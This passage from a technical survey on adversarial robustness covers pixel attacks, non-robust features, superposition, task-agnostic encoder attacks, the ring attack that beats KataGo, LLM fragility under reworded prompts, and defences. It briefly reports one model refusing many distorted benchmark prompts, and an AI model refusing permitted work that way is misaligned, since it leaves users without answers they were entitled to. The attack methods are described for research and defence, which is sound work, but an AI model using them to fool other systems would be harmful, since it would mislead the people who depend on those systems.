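They tried this on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, which leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, as the linear account predicts, and the networks still misclassified 86 to 90% of adversarial digits.

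One linear step fools a nonlinear network, which is good evidence that near-linearity makes attacks easy to find. The cup classifier is vulnerable because it adds up weak evidence from all over the image. If it put weights of 0.01 on only 1,000 values and ignored the rest, the attacker could move the score by 0.04 instead of 5.9. The linear account doesn't explain why training would favour using so many weak signals.

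### Patterns that predict but that people do not use

According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, training favours weak evidence because it is real evidence. They call a function $f$ of the image useful if it correlates with the correct label $y$, which is 1 or −1, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

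$$\mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Training a classifier only for accuracy favors neither robust nor non-robust features.

To show that such features exist, they slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested that network on normal pictures with correct labels.

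| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gives 10%. If every altered dog has the label "cat", a network that learned from the visible shapes would call every real dog a cat. The 43.7% accuracy in the last row is possible only if the faint alterations contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

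In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network trained to resist attacks and built pictures that preserved only what its last layer responded to. A new network trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was accurate even under attack. Since the training method was standard, near-linearity can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability, and the data must matter too.

Predictive patterns also explain why a perturbation designed for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. Attacks built for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these pictures.

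This is awkward for the idea of natural concepts, because the patterns meet most of the definition. Different learners find them, and they support correct inferences about new pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that, for a classifier, ears and a tail are no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. A defender could reply that all the pictures came from one collection, and that a concept should also help with other tasks and other sources of data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) similarly questions whether patterns extracted from networks trained on labels are useful features at all. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a network can't learn to classify anything, so predictive patterns are not the only cause of adversarial examples.

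### Features that share dimensions

The third explanation is superposition, the overlap between features that share an embedding's dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding puts cup and knife at opposite ends of one axis, and bowl and sponge at opposite ends of the other. The score for "cup" is then the evidence for a cup minus the evidence for a knife, and the score for "bowl" is the evidence for a bowl minus that for a sponge. An attacker can change each piece of evidence by 0.1.

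| | Cup | Bowl | Knife | Sponge | Score for "cup" | Score for "bowl" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| After | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The cup still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs "bowl". With a separate dimension for each object, the cup would have scored 0.9 and the bowl 0.8. The attacker put the bowl ahead by also changing the evidence for a knife and a sponge, which should have no bearing on whether the object is a cup or a bowl.

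*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. It was cautious about extending this to real networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further with a task like the one in the table, where the right answer is the class with the most evidence. With $W$ for the encoder and $w_j$ and $w_k$ for the directions of the true class and the attacker's target, they derived the most effective perturbation:

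$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

Attacks found by repeated gradient steps matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the gradient of the score difference points in exactly this direction. Their result on transfer is more informative. As the features in two networks became more similarly arranged, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, most of which they had modified to pass information through a narrow layer.

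Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a sufficient but not a necessary cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which tested toy models and ResNet18, a standard image network, similarly concludes that it is at least one cause. The three explanations can all be true of the same network. Near-linearity lets small changes add up, predictive patterns encourage the network to rely on faint detail during training, and overlap lets evidence about one object affect the score of another. But the explanations imply different remedies. If predictive patterns are the main cause, giving every feature its own dimension would leave most of the problem in place.

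### Attacks on the encoder itself

Faint patterns can pass through an encoder and affect the decisions that depend on its embeddings. Latent prediction encourages the encoder to drop unpredictable detail, but an attacker searches for whatever change the encoder responds to most instead of adding detail at random. Nothing in the usual training losses limits that response.

The attacker doesn't even need to know what the system is for. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, look for the perturbation that turns the embedding as far as possible from its original direction:

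$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(E(x+\delta) - \mu,\ E(x) - \mu\big), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255},$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding of many images. Subtracting $\mu$ removes any large component that all the embeddings share, which would otherwise keep the cosine similarity high, as it probably did for VideoPrism.

Pulfer and colleagues applied the method to 18 encoders, including DINOv2, the masked-reconstruction encoder MAE and I-JEPA, which learns by latent prediction. They compared images in which the typical change was about 1% of the brightness range. An attack designed to spoil classification did the most damage to classification but carried over poorly to other tasks. The attack on the embedding harmed several tasks at once, and they report that it also worked across data sets and model sizes. They describe a system built on frozen DINOv2 embeddings as robust but not secure,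 because its performance survives blur, flipping and JPEG compression but not a deliberate attack.

Image-text encoders are also vulnerable. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the internal structure of CLIP and other vision transformers, again without targeting a particular task. The attack disrupted classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation.

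A better readout can't fully repair this. Let the system's decision be $h(E(x))$, where $E$ is the encoder and $h$ is the readout. If an attacker finds a faint change that gives a picture of a cup the same embedding as a picture of a bowl, then $h$ must give both pictures the same answer, regardless of its training. A robot that uses one encoder to recognise cups, judge their distance and plan its grasp would get all three wrong at once. Agents that plan with world models are also vulnerable, and An and colleagues cite published attacks on these agents' policies, value estimates and predictions.

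Sharing an encoder also makes it harder to fix. PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, uses a frozen SigLIP encoder. *Dithering Defense* (2026) observes that training this encoder to resist attacks would require retraining the entire model.

Pulfer and colleagues mostly study attackers who know the encoder's weights, which is realistic for encoders that anyone can download. The attacker must also control the pixels. Attacking a kitchen robot this way means tampering with the camera feed or placing something in the scene, which is much harder than editing a file. The attacks are therefore a more urgent concern for a service that accepts uploaded images than for a robot arm in a locked laboratory.

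### Superhuman Go programs and the circular group

The board game Go is a test of whether the weakness disappears in a system that is far better than people at its task and searches ahead before it acts. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to guide its search. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and at about 64 visits it is already superhuman.

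*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo fails to detect the threat. The attack can succeed even when KataGo searches with ten million visits per move. One of the researchers learned to play the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

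Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, KataGo's developer had already begun starting at most a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions that contain such rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the older design was at fault. They trained a new attacker against each defence.

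| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Games the attacker won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
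| The same | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The transformer also lost to ring attacks. Defenders did reliably beat the attackers they had trained against, and new attackers generally won less often when the defender searched more. But the attack that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that changed its size or the arrangement of stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that people find them about equally easy to handle, and that amateurs readily learn to recognise the shape. The networks trained on many rings and still failed on the next variation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely meet positions that its own style avoids. The Othello network trained on championship games failed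 in a similar way when a test forced it into positions that strong players avoid.

### Reworded problems and irrelevant sentences

Attacks on pixels have no exact counterpart in text, because nobody can change a letter by 1/255. The closest test rewords a problem without changing the answer, or changes the names and numbers without changing the method. For example, a reworded problem might read, "Anna puts four cups on the table and then three more. Two of the cups are slightly chipped. How many cups are on the table?" A model that subtracts the two chipped cups has used a number just because it appeared in the problem.

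Mirzadeh and colleagues made this kind of failure famous in 2024 with the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. They turned 100 school-level problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. All 25 language models did worse on the new versions. In a further test, adding an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

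Part of that conclusion has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only 8 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. For 5 of the 8 models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

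A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the test can easily miss a small drop. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant sentences, so their criticism doesn't apply to the most dramatic result. All these models are now old, and it would be more useful to know how recent ones do.

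*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested eight models on problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, in 13 distorted forms. Some forms reversed every word or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. Others mixed two problems together, line by line or letter by letter, and asked for the answer to only one, which is a much stronger distraction than a single irrelevant sentence. The prompt always explained how to undo the distortion.

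GPT-5.4 lost about 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost more, mainly because it refused to answer many of the distorted prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% on average, and up to 100% on some distortions. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it ran past 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so some of these losses may come from models that reached the limit while unscrambling the text. The good results also need some caution, because the numbers and answers stayed the same and a model that had memorised a published problem could decode the text and recall the solution.

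Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested irrelevant text more directly. Before each question they placed 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words. They asked every question 20 times with such text and 20 times without, and calculated the change in accuracy $\Delta_i$ for each question $i$. The ordinary average of $\Delta_i$ can hide changes that cancel, so they also computed

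$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i| .$$

If the text turned two questions in 100 from always right to always wrong, and two others from always wrong to always right, the average change would be zero but the instability would be 4%. The table shows results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The last two columns are corrected for the changes that repeated sampling alone produces.

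| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Average drop in the worst-affected tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, but individual answers still flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero between models on two of the benchmarks, so badly written questions do not explain the flips. A model that was already unsure of a question was somewhat more likely to change its answer. These models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the instability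 but did not eliminate it.

Typing errors do more harm. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88% to 77% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physics. Swapped letters lowered it by only 1 and 7 points. In the model's reasoning mode, keyboard slips lowered accuracy by 14.7 points on average, more than for any other leading system in the test, and the paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage. The apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues may arise because meaningless text in front of a question leaves the question intact, whereas a keyboard slip damages it, and a long chain of reasoning can build on a misread word. With 100 questions per data set, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

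This weakness has shrunk a great deal in the strongest models but has not vanished. Irrelevant text barely changes their average scores, heavy distortion lowers GPT-5.4's scores by a few percent, and damaged spelling still lowers them by more than ten points on some tasks. Smaller models remain fragile. *The Wording Effect* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-4 was asked for the total thickness of four books and, after a change in sentence order, replied that it lacked the information. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to the prompt cut accuracy by 7% for GPT-5-nano and 36% for Gemma-2-2B.

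A single perturbation can also reverse the ranking of two models. *perturber* (2026) cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which this happened in 63% of cases. It adds that researchers write their own versions of each perturbation, so results from different studies, including those above, aren't directly comparable.

### Failures that count against having a concept

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from adversarial images that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts". Whether a failure supports such a strong conclusion depends on what the change to the input leaves intact, whether the failure is consistent, and how people who have the concept would do on the same input.

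The Go results are the strongest evidence here because the ring is a simple shape, its capture follows from the basic rules, amateurs learn to deal with it, and the programs keep losing to new versions of the attack after training on old ones. A player who could defend only against the exact rings in a textbook would not understand why rings are vulnerable.

Attacks on pixels count against a more specific claim, that the decision depends only on the concept. If a network calls a cup a bowl when the cup looks unchanged, it must be using something besides what makes the object a cup. This does not show that the embedding lacks information about cups, because the same network recognises ordinary cups well. Attackers can also fool a network with perturbations they computed for a different one, and people still recognise the object in those pictures. This weakens the objection that the comparison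 with people is unfair because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain.

If a language model regularly subtracts the chipped cups, or regularly fails to add four thicknesses after the sentences are reordered, that is real evidence that it doesn't grasp the quantities involved. A single flipped answer to a hard question is weak evidence, because a person torn between two answers may also choose differently on another day. In Zhang and colleagues' data, answers shifted most on the uncertain questions.

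Other failures may reflect limits that people share. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder for people too. Interleaved letters and damaged spelling test reading before they test mathematics. Golikov and colleagues call their distortions trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they did not measure how people do. *Sci-Rho* (2026) describes a problem that GPT-5.4 began to solve correctly, but the model moved away from the exact answer because the accompanying figure showed a point very close to zero, a mistake many students would also make.

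Settling such cases requires giving people and models the same altered problems. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) does this with puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, for instance by showing a puzzle both in its original form and mirrored. Mirroring a Sudoku does not change its logic, so a solver who relies on that logic should do equally well on both versions. The conditions still differ slightly, because people see the paired puzzles one after the other, while the models receive both in a single image.

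## Methods that make embeddings more robust, and what they cost

A designer can repair some of these failures by changing how the encoder and predictor learn, correcting them during use, or adding a procedure with a proven guarantee around the finished system. Every repair treats some differences between inputs as unimportant, so it can remove information that the task needs.

### Training on attacked images

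Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For a network with weights $\theta$ and loss $J_\theta$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

Adversarial training has two nested parts. The inner part looks for the small change to each image that does the most damage, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits this formulation to Madry and colleagues, along with the usual test on CIFAR-10, in which no pixel value may change by more than 8/255. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so it is approximated with several gradient steps on the pixels. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, because each weight update needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

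Testing with a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is, so researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Re-testing more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack showed that their published scores were often more than 10 points too high.

Papers on robust models usually leave out how accurate the same network would have been without the defence. Bunzel (2026) worked this out in *VanillaBench* for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. Among the models compared, which were published up to 2024, the most robust on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of clean pictures, so the robust one makes 59 more mistakes per thousand clean pictures.

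| Test | Largest change allowed | Mean accuracy, clean | Mean accuracy, attacked | Clean accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total length | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

(The total length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last column averages over the models for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design.) The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Distinguishing many similar classes may depend more on the faint patterns that adversarial training teaches a network to avoid. The ImageNet figure may be too low, because the ordinary networks in that comparison used their original training recipes, and newer recipes do better.

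More training data and larger models improve robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 grew with both and levelled off near 90%, partly because some adversarially altered images also fool people. That level is still a projection, since it is well above the best score Bunzel lists.

The gain in robustness carries over poorly to other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing. Colour is also a problem, because painting a light grey block red can lower a pixel's green value by 200 steps out of 255, and the training covered changes of only 8.

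The same method can harden an encoder without any labels. Let $E_0$ be the original image encoder of a model such as CLIP, and $E_\theta$ a copy in further training. The program solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \lVert E_\theta(x+\delta) - E_0(x) \rVert^2 \Big],$$

so that the new embedding of an attacked picture stays close to the old embedding of the clean one. If clean embeddings hardly move either, they still match the embeddings of their captions, and a larger system built on the encoder may need little or no retraining. That matters for models such as PaliGemma, where retraining the whole system would be expensive. However, the copy also learns the original encoder's mistakes. If $E_0$ confuses a red block with a red marker, the loss rewards $E_\theta$ for doing the same.

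### Merging frames with similar futures

*JEPA-Bisim* tries to remove the background from DINO-WM's embeddings. It keeps the frozen image encoder, which outputs 384 numbers for each of 196 image patches, and trains a second encoder that reduces each patch to 32 numbers. Two frames should end up close together if what happens next is similar. With $w$ and $w'$ for the reduced embeddings of two frames, $a$ and $a'$ for the actions that followed and $P$ for the predictor, the added loss is

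$$\Big( \lVert w - w' \rVert - \gamma\, \lVert P(w,a) - P(w',a') \rVert \Big)^2, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

Suppose two frames show the same position in a maze, but their different backgrounds put their embeddings a distance $d$ apart. If the agent takes the same action in both, the backgrounds don't change, so the predicted embeddings are also about $d$ apart. The loss is then $(1-\gamma)^2 d^2$, and training lowers it by shrinking $d$ towards zero.

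The same calculation applies to anything else that does not move, including the fixed T. On its own, the loss is lowest when every frame has the same embedding. *JEPA-Bisim* prevents this collapse with penalties like VICReg's, but relaxes them in the direction where the pretrained embeddings vary most, because in the maze that variation mainly reflects the background. In another scene, it might reflect something the planner needs. The published loss also uses two independently drawn actions, so two frames of the same state usually have different predicted futures, which pushes their embeddings apart. The paper argues that independent draws average over the policy's actions and stabilise training. However, they also mean that the loss only approximately merges states that have the same future.

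The table gives success rates in the maze, from 50 episodes per condition. "Randomised" is a DINO-WM trained with altered backgrounds in 40% of its data.

| Model | Familiar background | Large colour change | Large colour gradient | Moving dots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM | 80% | 56% | 48% | 78% |
| DINO-WM, randomised | 82% | 68% | 64% | 82% |
| *JEPA-Bisim* | 78% | 86% | 78% | 82% |

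With 50 episodes, the rise from 78% to 86% is probably due to chance, but the advantage over plain DINO-WM under strong changes is too large to be explained that way. This advantage depends on the pretrained encoder. A version that learned its encoder from scratch succeeded in 68% of episodes on the familiar background and only 26% after the large colour change.

The tradeoff is clearer on PushT, where both models were trained on 1,000 samples. In the familiar scene, *JEPA-Bisim* succeeded in 36% of episodes and DINO-WM in 48%. Averaged over five visual changes, *JEPA-Bisim* succeeded in about 33% and DINO-WM in about 25%. A user who expects the scene to stay the same would do better with DINO-WM. None of these tests changed the physics or used an attacker.

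### Predicting the future from noise

A perturbed embedding does less harm if the predictor can handle it. Huo, Song and Luo (2026) point out in *Flow-JEPA* that LeWorldModel's predictor trains only on clean embeddings but then runs on its own outputs, so an early deviation can spread through the whole plan. Their predictor generates all the future embeddings together. Given the current embedding and the planned actions, it turns random noise into future embeddings in eight small steps, much as LeWAM generates action proposals. It trains on mixtures of noise and the true future, so it is trained to turn disturbed trajectories into clean ones.

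Huo and colleagues tested this by adding a patch of random noise to the background, away from the agent and the objects.

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | LeWorldModel, noisy | Flow-JEPA, clean | Flow-JEPA, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom | 87% | 76% | 100% | 96% |
| Reacher | 86% | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| PushT | 96% | 58% | 96% | 90% |
| Cube | 74% | 58% | 82% | 66% |

On Cube, Flow-JEPA performed better but was no more robust, since both models lost 16 points. The PushT result is the most informative because Flow-JEPA used a frozen encoder taken from a model with the usual step-by-step predictor. The large gain there must therefore come from the predictor and not from steadier embeddings. The gain also held when both models had the same number of planning rounds.

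Huo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate the effect of predicting the whole future at once from that of training with noise. They also chose the type of starting noise separately for each task. They used a smaller patch on PushT than on the other tasks because the larger one reduced LeWorldModel to near-random performance. The perturbation was mostly random noise confined to one area, so nobody knows whether the method helps with a repainted canvas. Most of the method's extra computation at run time comes from using the predictor repeatedly. On 50 clean PushT episodes, eight steps took 43 seconds and 32 steps took 112 seconds, with no gain in success.

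### Building in a symmetry

Some changes follow a known rule. If the whole tabletop scene turns by 40 degrees, along with the push, the outcome turns by 40 degrees too. A network can have this rule in its structure, in which case it doesn't have to learn it from examples. The encoder $E$ and predictor $P$ are equivariant if, for every rotation $g$,

$$E(g \cdot o) = \rho(g)\,E(o), \qquad P\big(\rho(g) z,\ g \cdot a\big) = \rho(g)\,P(z, a),$$

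where $\rho(g)$ is a rotation of the embedding space. The embedding does not ignore the rotation, which would leave a planner unable to turn the block. It rotates with the scene.

Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, gives a short proof of what follows. Let $o'$ be the frame that follows $o$ after action $a$. The prediction error in the rotated scene is

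$$\lVert \rho(g) P(E(o), a) - \rho(g) E(o') \rVert = \lVert P(E(o), a) - E(o') \rVert ,$$

because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The error is therefore the same at every angle, whatever the weights are. A model that trained on a quarter of the circle is exactly as good on the rest.

An equivariant model's error is the same at every angle, whether that error is low or high. In a PushT test that used positions and directions, the equivariant model's squared error was 0.0105 at every angle, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. An ordinary network had an error of 0.017 at the angles it had trained on and up to 0.27 at others. But in a test with three-dimensional point clouds and limited data, the equivariant model's error was about 0.43 at every angle, which is not very good. Wang reports no advantage for equivariant networks at the angles used in training, although they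 were 4.5 to 7.4 times smaller.

The result also held on movements recorded from real robots. In a test on 40 episodes from DROID, which used the gripper's logged pose instead of camera images, the ordinary network's error grew about elevenfold under random rotations, while the equivariant network's error stayed constant. Training an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data closes most of the gap. Across Wang's tests, the error of a network trained this way was 1.06 to 1.46 times as high at the worst angles as at familiar ones.

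For control, the planner must have the same symmetry as the model. Over 48 PushT tasks with a matching planner, rotating the task did not change the equivariant model's final error in the block's angle, while the ordinary model's error grew by 3.7 degrees on average. A planner that limits each component of the action separately treats diagonal pushes differently from straight ones. With such a planner, rotating a task changed the equivariant model's result by up to 34 degrees, though the average change was not statistically significant.

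The symmetry built into the model also has to hold in the world. Rotating the table about a vertical axis doesn't change the physics, but tipping it sideways does, and a nearby wall breaks the symmetry unless it rotates too. When Wang broke the symmetry of a simulated world, the equivariant model's error at new angles rose, but it stayed below the ordinary model's even with more than half the symmetry gone. The guarantee doesn't cover blur, noise or changes in paint.

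### Updating the model while it works

Every time the arm acts, the next frame shows whether the prediction was right, and AdaJEPA (Wang and colleagues) uses this as training data. After each executed group of actions, it computes the usual prediction loss on the five most recent transitions, with a stop-gradient on the target, and takes one gradient step. By default it updates only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and it restores the original weights at the start of every episode.

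With the CEM planner, success in the simulated mazes changed as follows.

| Maze | Frozen model | Update last predictor layers | Update first predictor layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar physics | 84.0% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Agent with a fifth of the mass | 82.0% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| Twentyfold damping | 76.0% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Unseen layouts | 49.3% | 55.3% | 70.7% |

Both kinds of update also changed the last stage of the encoder. The standard deviations are mostly about 3 points, so the 21-point gain on new layouts is clear, but the gains under new physics are at most suggestive. The best layers to update depend on the type of change, which isn't known in advance when a robot enters an unfamiliar room. Updating the predictor alone worked about as well as updating both parts for new block shapes, but it worked less well for visual changes because the mismatch began in the encoder.

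The updates added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning, which took 0.24 to 9.5 seconds on a data-centre processor. They can also make up for scarce data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single block shape succeeded with that shape in 28.1% of episodes without updates and 60.8% with them. A model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached only 43.5% without updates.

But the update can correct only errors that show up in the prediction loss. In the earlier example, new paint makes the encoder place the block 0.4 too far along, so it outputs 0.4 when the block is at 0. The arm then pushes the block by 1.2. The predictor outputs 1.6, and the encoder also outputs 1.6, although the block is really at 1.2. Because the two match, the gradient is zero, and the arm still stops short of the goal. If the table had instead become sticky and the block had moved by only 0.6,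 the prediction would have been off by 0.6, and the update could have reduced that error.

### Discarding surprising input

Adapting to a camera full of glare makes little sense, and it may be better to stop using that camera. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, do this with DreamerV3, a world model that also reconstructs its input and predicts rewards. Before looking at a new frame $x$, the model has a probability distribution $p(z \mid h)$ for the next embedding, based on its history $h$. After looking, it has a second distribution, $q(z \mid h, x)$. Its surprise is the divergence between them,

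$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\, q(z \mid h, x)\ \Vert\ p(z \mid h)\,\big].$$

If the embedding is one number and both distributions are bell curves with standard deviation $s$, the surprise is the squared distance between their means divided by $2s^2$. Suppose the model predicts that the block is at 1.0, with $s = 0.1$. The surprise is 0.125 if a working camera puts the block at 1.05, and 200 if an overexposed one puts it at 3.0. The system selects the set of sensors with the lowest surprise. Seven sensors allow 127 such sets, so it uses a faster selection procedure, which usually did about as well as trying every set. It also has to be trained with sensors missing at random, because a missing sensor itself raises the surprise.

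With a single camera, the system compares each frame with the model's reconstruction of it. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the system tries to remove the noise. If that fails, it ignores the frame and acts on the model's prediction instead. These predictions become less accurate the longer the camera stays unusable.

The tests used two simulators, one for city driving, and covered noise, glare, jitter in brightness, occlusion, colour fringes and delayed frames. According to the appendices to the 2025 version of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, the ordinary agent in the driving tests with several sensors often fell to near-zero or negative scores as more sensors failed, while the filtered agent declined only mildly. Delayed frames hurt every method. An agent trained on random noise coped with moderate noise but did worse under glare. The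 filter handled both without training on either, so the gain carries over between kinds of corruption here. However, at least one sensor always stayed clean in these tests. When three quarters of the input was corrupted, the single-camera method also raised a standard quality score for clips from Cosmos, a video generator, from 0.755 to 0.810.

A real event can raise the model's surprise as much as a broken camera does. If a child steps into the road and only the front camera shows it, the set of sensors with the lowest surprise may exclude that camera. Zollicoffer and colleagues let the designer name sensors that the system must always use, but this helps only if the designer guesses the right ones. An attacker could also look for a change that misleads the model without raising its surprise, and the tests don't include such an attack.

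### A guarantee from added noise

A defence that survives today's attacks may fail against tomorrow's. Randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and colleagues, replaces the test with a proof. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with a total length below

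$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left.

The proof works because a small perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the two clouds still overlap. A shift of length $r$ can lower the probability of the top answer to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ at worst, and raise the runner-up's to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the formula gives

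$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64 .$$

At that distance both worst-case probabilities reach 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

For pixel values between 0 and 1, a guarantee with a radius of 0.64 covers changing a single value by up to 64% of its range. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, each can change by only 0.0017, less than half of one step of 1/255. The ImageNet attacks in Bunzel's comparison can change every value by up to 4/255, so their length can be nearly ten times the radius. The guarantee also doesn't cover painting a grey block of 1,000 pixels red. If that lowers the green and blue values by 0.8, the change has a length of 36, more than 50 times the radius.

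The classifier has to recognise pictures through noise whose standard deviation is half the brightness range, which tends to lower its accuracy. More noise would enlarge the radius if $p_A$ stayed the same, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. Each decision also needs many runs of the encoder. If we run it on 1,000 noisy copies of one picture and 925 get the same answer, we can be 99% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.9. The proof applies to a choice among classes, so it doesn't directly cover a planner that compares distances between embeddings.

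### Deciding which differences matter

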